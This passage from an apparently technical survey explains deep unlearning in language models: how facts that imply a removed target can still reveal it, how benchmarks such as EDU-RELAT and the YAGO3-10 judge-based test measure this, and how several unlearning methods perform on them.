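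Whether this counts as forgetting depends on what the person who asked for it wanted. If Ada Venn only wants to keep strangers who use a company's chatbot from learning where she works, a reliable refusal is enough, and Shah and colleagues' view that inaccessibility is what matters seems to favour this approach. If she wants the company to stop holding the information, MUNCH makes things worse, because the company must now keep both the original model, which still has the fact, and a written list of what it was supposed to forget. The company also couldn't publish the system for others to run without giving them both. Choi and colleagues accept that MUNCH does not erase multi-hop knowledge from the weights and that an attacker might still extract it. They chose this method partly because they consider training the knowledge out risky.

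MUNCH can also fail as a filter. It refuses when one part of a question asks for a forgotten fact, so it would let through a question that reaches Tarn by way of the Glacier Lab if the unlearned model has kept the facts along that route.

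## Facts that can be deduced by rule in an invented family

A filter that blocks the answer to where Ada Venn works may still let through the two facts about the Glacier Lab that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues built a test for this kind of leak. They trained models on facts about an invented family, tried to make each model forget one fact, and used a program to check whether that fact still followed from the ones the model had kept. The model only answers simple questions, and the program does the reasoning.

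### How one fact follows from others

A logical rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, with letters in place of names. Wu, Yadav and colleagues illustrate the idea with three facts:

- (Camila, child, Wyatt)
- (Camila, husband, Xavier)
- (Wyatt, father, Xavier)

If A's husband is C and B's father is C, then B is A's child. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", this rule is (A, husband, C) ∧ (B, father, C) → (A, child, B). In the invented family, Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are both Xavier, so Wyatt is Camila's child. A developer who removes only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child hides very little, because it still follows from the other two facts.

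The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set plus everything the rules yield from it. A program computes it by applying every rule to the facts, adding the conclusions to the set, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. Let K be the facts the model held before unlearning, R the rules, and Ω(K, R) the closure. Let U be the facts the model lost during unlearning, so that K \ U remains. The model has deeply unlearned the target fact k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R).

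A model that lost every fact would meet this definition, so the definition alone doesn't identify which facts had to be removed. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce. Restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. Camila's family has two such sets, one with the child and husband facts and the other with the child and father facts. Both include the target, the child fact, because the closure always includes every fact the model still holds.

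### Searching for the facts that have to go

With three facts and one rule, a reader can find the minimal sets by eye. This is harder when a supporting fact itself follows from other facts. Suppose the model also holds (Xavier, wife, Camila) and there are two more rules: if C's wife is A, then A's husband is C; and if B's father is C and C's wife is A, then A's child is B. Removing the child and husband facts is no longer enough, because both can be deduced again using the wife fact.

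Wu, Yadav and colleagues find a minimal set as follows:

1. Put the target in the set.
2. Find every way in which the rules can yield a fact that is in the set. If none of the premises of such a deduction is in the set yet, choose one and add it.
3. Repeat step 2 for the facts just added, until every deduction that ends in the set also has a premise in the set.
4. Drop any fact that the model never held, since there is nothing to remove.
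5. Prune the set by putting its facts back one at a time. If the target still cannot be deduced, leave that fact out for good.

Step 4 is necessary because the search runs over the whole closure. If the model had learned that Xavier's wife is Camila but not that Camila's husband is Xavier, the husband fact would still be in the closure. The search could choose it, find that it follows from the wife fact, and add the wife fact too, although only the wife fact would need removing.

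The search works because it stops only when every deduction of a fact in the set uses at least one premise that is also in the set. At that point, no fact in the set, including the target, can be deduced from the facts outside it.

Pruning is necessary because step 2 can choose more facts than necessary. The target now follows from the husband and father facts, and also from the father and wife facts. If the program chooses the father fact, it breaks both deductions and ends with two facts, the child and the father. But it might choose the husband fact to break the first deduction and the father fact to break the second. It would then also have to add the wife fact, because the husband fact follows from it, and the set would contain all four facts.

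Suppose the program now puts back the husband fact, then the wife fact. The target still can't be deduced after either step, so both facts stay out of the set. Putting the father fact back would make the target deducible, so that fact stays in the set. The result is again the child and father facts. If the program had put the father fact back first, the result would have been the child, husband and wife facts. Both sets are minimal, although one has two facts and the other has three.

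There are usually too many minimal sets to list. Suppose that a target follows from 20 separate pairs of facts. Breaking all 20 deductions requires removing one fact from each pair, so there are 2 to the power of 20 minimal sets, which is more than a million. Finding the smallest set is also hard when the pairs share facts. This is the vertex cover problem, which involves choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. No known method for it is sure to stay fast as the network grows. Wu, Yadav and colleagues therefore use an approximate search that collects a varied sample of minimal sets. It found between 6 and 17 sets for more than half of the facts in their data.

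### Scoring partial success

The sets make it possible to score a model that has lost some of the right facts but not all of them. Write U* for a minimal deep unlearning set, ∩ for the overlap of two sets, and vertical bars for the number of facts in a set. The two measures are:

deletion recall = the highest value, over all sets U*, of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

Deletion recall is the share of the facts that had to go which did go, measured against whichever minimal set the model has come closest to losing. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept, with the same set U* deciding which facts count as "other". In the family with three facts and one rule, the scores are:

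| Facts the model has lost | Deletion recall | Accuracy | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target (Camila's child) | 1/2 | 1/1 | yes |
| The target and Camila's husband | 2/2 | 1/1 | no |
| All three | 2/2 | 0/1 | no |

If the model loses only the target, recall is 1/2, because it has lost one of the two facts in either minimal set. Accuracy is 1, because the model keeps the one fact outside that set. If it also loses the husband fact, it has lost a complete minimal set, so recall rises to 1. Accuracy stays at 1, because it counts only facts outside the set. If the model loses all three facts, recall is still 1, but accuracy falls to 0. Once the husband fact was lost, the model didn't need to lose the father fact, which was the only one left to keep.

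Wu, Yadav and colleagues use a sample of minimal sets, so they can underestimate recall but never overestimate it. The formula takes the highest value among the sampled sets, and adding more sets could raise that value but not lower it.

With a complete list, any recall below 1 means that the target can still be deduced. If a model has lost enough facts that the target can't be deduced, those facts must contain some minimal set, and recall against that set is 1. A model that has lost four of the five facts in its closest minimal set has a recall of 0.8, but the target can still be deduced from the facts it kept. Recall can also hide which facts are missing. A model that lost the husband fact and kept the target would score 1/2, the same as a model that lost the target and kept the husband fact, although the first model would state the target outright.

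Penalizing a method for losing all three facts is a deliberate choice that not all researchers make. Wang and colleagues count a line of inference as broken once the model fails on any one of its facts. They check for damage on 30 facts sampled from within three links of the target's subject and object, but they exclude the target and every fact on its supporting paths. A method that removed both the husband fact and the father fact would therefore lose nothing on their check. Under the accuracy formula of Wu, Yadav and colleagues, it would lose accuracy for the fact it didn't need to remove. Their formula suits someone like Ada Venn, who doesn't want the model to forget which lab she directs if removing the other link would be enough.

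### One hundred invented people

The first version of the dataset, EDU-RELAT, contains 100 invented people, 400 facts about family relations, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The family facts use 11 relations, most commonly child, father and mother. The biographical facts give each person's birth year, birthplace and job.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues tried to make this family plausible. A child's birth year depends on the mother's, and couples are reasonably close in age. Children are usually born in the same American state as their parent, and otherwise their birth state is drawn according to how the population is distributed. Jobs come from lists that GPT-4 wrote for each decade from 1900 to 2020, so that they suit the period. People take their father's surname, and a woman occasionally takes her husband's.

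Researchers know what a model has learned about an invented family because they taught it. The program needs a complete list of the facts the model knows, because one missing supporting fact can make a failure look like success. A public knowledge base such as Wikidata covers real families, but it has gaps, and different models know different parts of it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a similar reason for using fictional characters, who are very unlikely to appear in the text from which a model first learned. Wu, Yadav and colleagues trained each model on questions and answers about the family, going through the whole set 10 times (15 for one model) so that it memorised everything.

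A later version of the study replaces EDU-RELAT with Eval-DU, which has 862 facts about 100 people, and adds real facts from MQuAKE, although these allow deductions of only one step. It also adds a third measure, Success-DU, which, as its name suggests, concerns outright success at deep unlearning, whereas recall gives credit for partial removal. The conclusion is still that current methods either fail to unlearn a fact deeply or remove too many unrelated facts.

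### What it costs to forget one fact

For the EDU-RELAT experiment, Wu, Yadav and colleagues picked 55 target facts, five from each of the 11 family relations. Each run removed one target from a model that knew the whole family. They used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), and Meta's Llama2-7b (7 billion) and Llama3-8b (8 billion).

They tested gradient ascent, NPO, the task-vector method and Who's Harry Potter. The last two both train a copy of the model until it overfits the target. Who's Harry Potter then lowers the probability of each next word in proportion to how much the copy raised it.

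Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of training steps. The researchers tried five to seven strengths per method and recorded the accuracy once deletion recall had reached 0.8. The averages over the 55 targets were:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
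| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. At a recall of 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b. In forgetting one fact, the model lost nearly a quarter of the others, roughly 160 of the 700. None of that loss was necessary, because accuracy excludes the facts that had to be forgotten. Even at that recall, the target may still be deducible. With accuracy at 0.8 or more, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama2-7b and 0.73 on Llama3-8b, while NPO reached 0.70 and 0.44.

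Removing only the target was easier, and gradient ascent could do it without a significant loss of accuracy. Wu, Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the task, since deep unlearning of a single fact in EDU-RELAT can require removing more than ten. A simpler reason is also that they gave each method only the target to unlearn, and nothing in the training directed it at the husband or father facts. Any loss of a supporting fact was a side effect, and a method that relies on side effects to remove ten particular facts is likely to remove many others too.

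Who's Harry Potter has few side effects. It lowers the probability of a word only if the overfitted copy made that word more likely. Training the copy on "Wyatt" as Camila's child may not make "Xavier" more likely as the answer to who Wyatt's father is. If it doesn't, the formula leaves that answer unchanged at any strength. The researchers raised the strength to 100 million, and recall still leveled off at a low value. The method's very low scores in the table reflect this failure to reach a recall of 0.8, not damage to the model.

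NPO is supposed to be gentler than gradient ascent, but it did worse on three of the four models. One possible reason is that the researchers, following earlier work, set β in its formula to 0.1. The formula then implies that NPO's push on the answer falls to half its initial strength only when the answer has become about 60,000 times less probable. Until then NPO behaves much like gradient ascent, so this weakening can have had little effect in short runs. The researchers also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) twice as large for NPO as for gradient ascent.

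Gradient ascent on the two Llama models, at a recall of 0.8, kept more than 0.8 of the biographical facts but only 0.6 of the family facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues explain that family facts are closer to the targets, which are themselves family facts. The type of answer may also matter. A question about a relative has a person's name as its answer, while a question about a birthplace or a job has a state or an occupation. Gradient ascent on "Wyatt" could make the model worse at answering with names in general. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare family facts about Camila's close relatives with family facts about people far from her in the graph.

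Larger models did better with every method except Who's Harry Potter. Gradient ascent scored between 0.06 and 0.15 higher on the Llama models than on the two small ones. The researchers suggest that larger models better represent how facts are connected, so that losing one fact affects the facts that imply it. That would be encouraging, since the models in use today are far larger than any of these.

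But the settings also differed. For gradient ascent, the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the small models and 1 × 10⁻⁵ on the Llama models, and the number of steps doubled from one setting to the next. Larger steps make a model more likely to jump from too little forgetting to too much, and the researchers would then miss the best point in between. A finer range of settings might raise some of the scores in the table and could narrow the gap between large and small models, but it is less likely to lift the small models to 0.8.

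### Clues outside the rules

Making the family plausible also made some of its facts guessable. Eval-DU includes the fact that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry. A model that had lost this fact could still guess that the father is an older man named Perry, and there cannot be many of those among 100 people. Birth years narrow the choice further, and so do birthplaces, because parents and children tend to share a state. Guessing this way doesn't count as deduction. A surname is part of a person's label in the graph, not a fact in it, so no rule can use it.

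If the model correctly guesses a supporting fact that it has lost, the program treats that fact as kept, and recall comes out too low. If it correctly guesses a fact that it was supposed to keep but has lost, accuracy comes out too high. A more serious problem, which neither score measures, is that a model could reach a recall of 1 and still give a good idea of who Reid's father is through his name.

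The surname clue is strongest for fathers, brothers and the children of men. It is less useful for identifying mothers, since most women in the dataset keep their own father's surname. Comparing targets by relation would show how much the clue matters. A better control would be to train a new model on every fact except the target and one minimal set, and count how often it names the right person anyway. That rate is the lowest we could reasonably expect from an unlearned model.

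### Certain rules and a patient questioner

The 48 rules always hold in the invented family, but many rules about real families have exceptions. The rule that a husband's child is also his wife's fails if Xavier had Wyatt with another woman before he married Camila. Applying it to real people would require a model to forget a true and harmless fact to block a conclusion that might be false. Wei and colleagues drop the assumption of certainty.

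The verdict also depends on which rules are on the list. Adding a rule can enlarge the closure but never shrink it, so a model that fails with 48 rules will also fail with any longer list that includes them, whereas a model that passes might fail with 60. The failures in the experiment are therefore more secure than a success would have been. To claim that a method had deeply unlearned a fact, a researcher would also have to argue that the list covered every inference a person would readily make.

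The program also makes deductions more thoroughly than most people would, because it has the model's answers about the whole family and applies every rule until nothing new follows. Someone who wanted to know about Camila's children would start with fewer answers. They could ask who her husband is, but the father fact is stored as "Wyatt's father is Xavier", so they would next have to ask who Xavier's children are, and the model may not be able to answer in that direction. Otherwise they would need to suspect Wyatt already or check the names one by one, which would take a few minutes for 100 people but far longer for the population of a country. However, the program uses only facts in the dataset, while a real questioner may have a wedding announcement or a photograph that supplies the missing premise.

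The test also doesn't show that the model itself would make the connection. This hardly matters for a privacy request, but for a chatbot that answers one question from each member of the public, the multi-hop questions that Choi and colleagues used are closer to the actual risk.

The program's reasoning is sound, but its input comes from the model's answers to single questions, and one failed question is weak evidence that a supporting fact has been forgotten, too. If a model no longer answers "Who is Wyatt's father?" but does answer another wording, the program would count the father fact as forgotten and might conclude that the target can't be deduced. A thorough version would test each of the ten or more facts in a minimal set with several wordings, and some methods that now seem half successful would probably score lower.

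Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri avoid part of this problem by scoring a model on descriptions it did not see during its training on the facts or during unlearning. The score is the average probability with which the model completes them.

### How the model learned the family

EDU-RELAT presents each fact as a separate question and answer. Real facts about a person usually appear together, in a biography or a news report, and Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that combining facts this way changes how well unlearning works. They extended Eval-DU with several wordings of each fact and with paragraphs that combine many facts about one person, then trained models on the same knowledge in different forms. They tested gradient ascent and the task-vector method, using a score on which 0.5 means that a model loses the facts it should forget and the facts it should keep at the same rate.

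The scores were generally around 0.6 or above when each fact had its own text. On the family data, the scores fell to about 0.5 when the model had learned the facts from mixed paragraphs, so the methods could not single out one fact at all. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph helped substantially, and so did trying to make the model forget everything in a paragraph.

Wording also mattered. Unlearning was harder when the model had seen the facts to forget in three wordings and the other facts in one. It was easier when the model had seen every fact in three wordings than when it had seen every fact in one. The researchers think varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way.

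This work measured ordinary unlearning, but it suggests that EDU-RELAT was a fairly easy test. If a model had learned about Camila from a paragraph on her marriage and children, unlearning might remove the supporting facts along with the target, which would raise deletion recall. It would probably also remove everything else in the paragraph, which would lower accuracy. The four methods failed even though the facts were separated, so they could well do worse on a real person's biography.

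The usual way to limit such damage is to keep training the model on the facts it should retain, as Choi and colleagues did. None of the four methods in the EDU-RELAT experiment included this step, so a developer who included it might achieve higher accuracy. In deep unlearning, however, an ordinary list of facts to retain would include Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, since nobody asked the model to forget either of them. Training on that list would strengthen the facts from which the target can be deduced. A developer would first have to decide which of them the model should also forget, and that requires the graph, the rules and a search for minimal sets before unlearning begins.

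## Supporting facts taken from a public knowledge base and weighed by a second model

The program that searched the invented family for deductions needed a complete list of facts and rules without exceptions. Nobody has either for real people, places and companies. Wei and colleagues instead use a public knowledge base to choose what to ask the model, keep the facts it affirms with enough confidence, and have a second language model judge how strongly those facts point to the target.

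They define success by degree. An unlearning method succeeds at level γ if a judge who saw every fact the model still holds would rate the inferability of the target at γ or less. The ordinary test, which asks only about the target, is a special case in which the judge sees one fact. Nobody can list every fact a model holds, so in practice the judge sees facts near the target.

### Collecting what the model still affirms

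The knowledge base is YAGO3-10, which draws on Wikipedia, Wikidata and the dictionary-like database WordNet. It has over a million triples, 123,182 entities and 37 kinds of relation. Wei and colleagues chose it partly because language models usually train on Wikipedia and so have probably learned many of its facts. For each model, they picked 200 target facts that the model affirmed confidently before unlearning.

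After unlearning, a program walks outwards from each target's subject towards its object:

1. It takes every entity within three links of the subject in YAGO3-10 and asks the model which relations, if any, run from the subject to that entity.
2. It does the same again from each entity that the model has confidently linked to the subject.
3. It asks whether the subject, or any entity reached so far, has a link to the target's object.
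4. It throws away every triple that doesn't lie on a route from the subject to the object. A route can have at most three triples.

If Ada Venn were in YAGO3-10, the program would start from her and find that she directs the Glacier Lab, then search from the lab and find that it is part of the Norrholm Institute. It would keep both triples because together they connect her to the Institute. It would also keep the target if the model's output still affirmed it.

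YAGO3-10 supplies only the names and the kinds of relation. If the model affirms a link that YAGO3-10 lacks, the program keeps the link whether or not it is true.

Each question names two entities and a relation, asks whether the relation holds, and offers the answers Yes, No and Unknown. Wei and colleagues first gave the model two entities and a list of relations to choose from, but it often picked relations that did not exist. Offering Unknown as an answer made the model more accurate. They chose the final wording by testing candidates on 370 true triples and 370 plausible false ones.

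### How sure the model has to be

A model's Yes comes with a probability, which can differ from how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent of those answers are right. Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in the study, was right far more often than its probabilities implied, with an average gap of 0.475 between probability and accuracy. Wei and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.031 with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the other model, the gap fell from 0.083 to 0.067. They also tried asking the models how confident they were, but the numbers were unreliable.

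They then measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Write p for the calibrated probability of each of the three answers:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over Yes, No and Unknown)

If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first two answers contribute 0.5 each and the third contributes nothing, so the entropy is 1. If they are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the contributions are about 0.137, 0.216 and 0.216, and the entropy is about 0.57. The program keeps a triple if Yes is the most probable answer and the entropy is at most 1.

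| Yes | No | Unknown | Entropy | Does the program keep the triple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | yes, at the limit |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.18 | no |

In the last two rows, the model gives Yes the same probability, but the program keeps one triple and drops the other because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is split between No and Unknown. An unlearning method that moves probability from Yes to both other answers will therefore seem to remove more facts than one that moves the same amount to No alone. A threshold on the probability of Yes would treat the two methods alike.

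Wei and colleagues also varied the limit. Lowering it, so that only more confident answers counted, made unlearning look more effective, and they conclude that ignoring weakly held facts overstates forgetting. The direction of this result is expected, since a lower limit leaves the judge with fewer facts. It is harder to tell whether a Yes with a probability of 0.55 reflects weak knowledge or a guess. They count it as knowledge, which is the cautious choice for a privacy test.

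### A score from 0 to 5

The judge is o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the target and the surviving triples with their entropies, and is instructed to treat those triples as true and use no other knowledge. It then gives a score from 0 (nothing connects the triples to the target) to 5 (the triples establish the target almost beyond doubt). A score of 3 or more means someone could reasonably infer the target.

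The target or a close synonym gets a 5 if it remains with low entropy. Several confident routes of two or three triples can also get a 5. One worked example in the judge's instructions is about whether Einstein lived in the United States. The model is unsure that he worked at Princeton University, but more confident that Princeton is in New Jersey and that New Jersey is in the United States. This route gets a 3 because the first link is uncertain.

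The judge scores each target before and after unlearning, and these scores give the main measure:

unlearning effectiveness score = average over targets of (score before − score after) / score before

A target that drops from 5 to 2 contributes 0.6. One that stays at 5 contributes nothing, and one that rises from 3 to 4 contributes about −0.33. Wei and colleagues also compute a direct version, in which the judge receives only the target triple and the model's confidence in it.

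Because the score is an average, it can hide whether a particular fact can still be inferred, which is what a person asking for privacy most wants to know. An effectiveness of 0.6 could mean that every target fell from 5 to 2, so that by the judge's standard nobody could reasonably infer any of them. It could also mean that 60 per cent of the targets could no longer be inferred at all, while the other 40 per cent were as easy to infer as before. The share of targets that still score 3 or more would distinguish these cases.

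Another measure, support retention, is the share of the triples collected before unlearning that the program collects again afterwards, averaged over targets. Wei and colleagues call it recall and cite Wu, Yadav and colleagues for it, but lower values are better, unlike for deletion recall in the invented-family test. A support retention of 0.9 means that almost all the supporting facts remain, whereas a deletion recall of 0.9 is nearly a success.

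Deletion recall also covers only a smallest sufficient set of removals, whereas support retention covers every supporting fact near the target. If all the routes to a target pass through one triple, a model that has lost only that triple could have high support retention even though nobody could infer the target.

### What happened to the five methods

Wei and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, random labels, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. Random labels trains the model on random words in place of the right answer. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on the facts to keep. SCRUB trains the model to match its original outputs on the facts to keep and to differ from them on the facts to forget.

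They applied each method to all of a model's weights and, separately, through LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They presented the targets as plain sentences and as the Yes, No or Unknown questions they used for testing. With two models, this made 40 combinations.

To check for damage, they measured the share of 2,000 neighbouring facts, excluding the supporting ones, on which the model gave the same answer as before. They stopped each method at the last pass over the data that kept this share above 0.8, or at the pass with the highest share if none did.

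Counting the supporting facts lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20 per cent in 33 of the 40 combinations. The fall was smaller for NPO with LoRA and question-form training on Llama, from 0.690 to 0.585, or about 15 per cent. These are five of the combinations:

| Model and method | Form of training | Direct score | Score with supporting facts | Support retention | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
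|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO, LoRA | question | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, all weights | sentence | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.489 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, SCRUB, all weights | question | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.043 | 0.607 |
| Llama, SCRUB, all weights | question | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.236 | 0.145 |
| Llama, gradient ascent, LoRA | sentence | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.231 | 0.960 |

The percentages exaggerate the effect of supporting facts because many of the direct scores were tiny. Random labels with LoRA and sentences, for example, fell from 0.027 to 0.017 on Llama, a drop of 37 per cent, but the method had barely removed anything. In the only 12 combinations with a direct score above 0.5, supporting facts lowered the score by 2 to 31 per cent, and by less than 20 per cent in seven.

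The more basic problem is that the methods mostly failed the ordinary test or passed it by damaging the model. Of the 12 combinations with a direct score above 0.5, only the first two in the table left more than 80 per cent of the answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. SCRUB, applied to all of Llama's weights, removed nearly every target but changed 85 per cent of those answers.

Wei and colleagues observe that when a model keeps its neighbouring answers, it tends to keep the supporting facts too, which leaves more ways to infer the target. Gradient ascent, in the last row of the table, is an exception. It kept 96 per cent of the neighbouring answers and only 23 per cent of the supporting facts, but the targets stayed almost as inferable as before. The model still affirmed most of them outright, so the judge hardly needed the supporting facts. The share of supporting facts a model keeps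 therefore means little unless the model no longer affirms the target itself.

The first row is also odd because the model lost 94 per cent of the supporting facts yet gave the same answer on 94 per cent of the neighbouring ones. The way the test selects facts may explain this. The program kept only supporting facts that the model answered Yes to before unlearning. The answer for a neighbouring fact could also be No or Unknown, and the fact counts as preserved if that answer stays the same. Training the model against Yes on questions of this form might teach it to say Yes less often, which would make supporting facts appear forgotten while leaving many neighbouring answers unchanged.

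Wei and colleagues come close to this explanation when they say that training in question form targets particular outputs, such as "Yes", and can suddenly change how a model behaves. If this explanation is right, some of the 0.585 reflects a habit of denying facts rather than a loss of knowledge. Asking about the same facts with open questions would show how much.

### The architects of Brookfield Place

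One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Before unlearning, Llama affirmed this with an entropy of 0.252. Afterwards the entropy was 1.127, over the limit, so the direct test would count the fact as forgotten. But Llama still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, with an entropy of 0.512, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, with an entropy of 0.441. The judge could still infer the target from these two facts.

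This deduction is loose, because a firm with a well-known connection to a property company may not have designed a particular building that the company owns. The two facts would support the guess of someone who already suspects the answer, but would be of little help to someone with no idea who designed the building.

Other cases would count as failures on any view of forgetting. After unlearning that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers, the model still affirmed that he worked at Wanderers, which for a footballer means almost the same thing. The judge's scale treats a near-synonym as a direct statement of the target, so the effectiveness score mixes leaks of this kind with inferences from separate facts. Reporting the two separately would show how many failures depend on the controversial idea that a model must also forget the facts from which the target can be inferred.

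### How far the judge agrees with people

Wei and colleagues checked the judge on 50 targets, hiding some of the supporting facts at random so that the evidence varied in strength. The average of three scores from the judge correlated strongly with the average of three doctoral students' ratings. The researchers also read the judge's reasoning on all 50 targets and found no case where it relied on outside information.

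The judge and the human raters both made mistakes where they disagreed. One target, about the location of a Polish district, appeared word for word among 47 surviving triples. The judge gave it a 5, but a human rater overlooked it and gave it a 0. People tend to miss routes that the judge finds when they have 50 to 100 triples to read, while the judge sometimes missed routes of several steps.

The most revealing disagreement concerns the town of Mooresville, whose county was the target. The judge gave the surviving facts a 1 and a human gave them a 4. The human had found this route:

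- Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County.
- Mecklenburg County is in Pineville.
- Pineville is in Iredell County.

The conclusion, that Mooresville is in Iredell County, matches the target. But Pineville is a town, and a county cannot lie inside a town. The human was right under the rules, which require the judge to take every surviving triple as true. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts they collect are wrong but treat them as the model's knowledge anyway. That is reasonable for describing what the model will say, but less so for measuring leakage, because these three answers would leave a person confused about where Mooresville is, and no better informed.

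Reading the judge's reasoning also can't fully rule out that it used outside knowledge. The judge presumably knows many of these public facts and might find a loose route more convincing when it ends at something true. A stronger check would give the judge false targets with routes of the same quality. If it scored them as highly as the true ones, its own knowledge would not explain the scores.

### What the knowledge base leaves out

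The walk finds supporting facts only among entities near the target in YAGO3-10, so the test misses any route through other entities. This makes it too lenient for the people most likely to ask for privacy. Ada Venn is not famous enough for an encyclopedia, so a graph drawn from Wikipedia would offer few names to ask about, even if the model had been trained on her whole professional history from a university website. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the collected facts may be incomplete and that a real adversary could reason better than their judge.

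The program also queries the model only about links that start at the subject or at entities the walk reaches, never about links that start at the target's object. YAGO3-10 has a relation for an organisation's members, so the program could miss that the model affirms that the Norrholm Institute has Ada Venn as a member, which reveals her employer.

In another respect the test is harsher than real life. Its questions name both entities, and in the third step the program generates questions about the target's object, which is the answer. As with the invented family, a stranger would first have to suspect the answer. That is easier with a celebrity, for whom there are few plausible answers to try, than with a private person.

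### Whether inference from innocent facts is a failure

Even with a perfect version of this test, the best achievable score would be unknown. As with Ada Venn's employer, a model retrained without the documents that name the architects of Brookfield Place could still hold facts that point to them, so even exact unlearning could have an effectiveness below 1. Nobody knows how far below, so a score of 0.585 could be far from the best achievable result or fairly close to it.

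Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, run into the same conflict on a different problem. They start from exact unlearning, but they want the knowledge itself to be unrecoverable, so they extend the deletion to any training example whose absence would noticeably lower the chance of recovering the target. In their example, a company wants a model to forget that Acme plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million, and another document puts Acme's largest investment that year at about $850 million. The model may keep that document's content under the retraining standard, but probably not under theirs.

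Testing every example in this way would require retraining the model once per example. Khan and colleagues instead link training examples that share entities, relations, values or meaning. They then train the model to forget the requested examples and, less strongly, the examples most closely linked to them. They tested this on GPT-2 Medium with questions about invented authors. When the model had to forget whole answers, it still gave an answer very close to the target on about 47 per cent of the probing prompts, compared with about 93 per cent when they unlearned only the requested examples.

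Whether it is legitimate to remove the supporting facts as well depends on who has a claim on them. In the Acme case, the same company owns both documents and can choose to have both removed. Nobody has a similar claim on the fact of who owns a Toronto office building, and people who ask about it deserve a correct answer. Ada Venn's case falls in between. She could reasonably ask a developer to also remove the fact that she directs the lab, because it is about her, but the lab's place in the Institute is a fact about other people's organisation. When a test flags the inference, the developer learns that there is a choice to make, but the result can't show that leaving the facts in place was an error.

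Retraining is not a perfect standard either. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment that applied the same unlearning to versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had been through six different sequences of earlier training. Unlearning made only the targeted wording less probable after four of the sequences, but also suppressed an alternative wording after the other two. The paper calls the broader effect deep forgetting, though the term refers to the loss of paraphrases, not of facts that imply the target. If the order of training matters this much, a single test result depends on the model's history as well as the unlearning method.

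### Finding the routes and cutting them

A developer who decides that the model must also lose the ability to infer a fact needs to know which supporting facts to remove. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues, a group that shares several members with Wei's, published a method for choosing them. The method questions the model to find the supporting facts, picks a small set whose removal breaks every inference path it found, and applies an ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient ascent or NPO, to that set and the target facts.

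The search draws its facts from the original model instead of a public knowledge base. It prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, collects the entities in the reply, checks how each relates to the subject, and repeats from each new entity until it reaches the target's object or a length limit. It also looks for entities represented inside the model but missing from its reply, using the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activity in the model's middle layers into words. Adding these hidden entities raised the number of usable routes from subject to object from 828 to 1,376 on the Gemma model in the study and from 2,218 to 2,618 on the Qwen model. A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then discards routes that don't support the target, and a multiple-choice test discards those that include a fact the original model gets wrong.

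To choose what to remove, Wang and colleagues give each fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it and look for the cheapest set of facts that breaks every route. This is the minimum cut of a network, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly. Suppose the search finds two routes from Ada Venn to the Norrholm Institute:

- She directs the Glacier Lab (0.6), which is part of the Institute (0.8).
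- She runs a field station (0.5), which belongs to the Glacier Lab (0.9), which is part of the Institute (0.8).

The method chooses the cut with the lowest total confidence. Removing her two roles would break both routes, with a total of 1.1. Removing the link between the lab and the Institute would also break both, with a total of 0.8, so the method removes that link, even though it is more certain than either role alone. The method can therefore remove a fact that isn't about her. Because it uses confidence as a measure of a fact's value, it will also give a low value to an obscure fact that a few people rely on.

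Wang and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B-Base, both several times larger than the models Wei and colleagues used. The test facts came from the seven Harry Potter novels, which were probably in both models' training data. Wang and colleagues used language models to extract a graph of 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples from the books, then chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting routes as targets. One such fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which can be inferred from their having the same parents.

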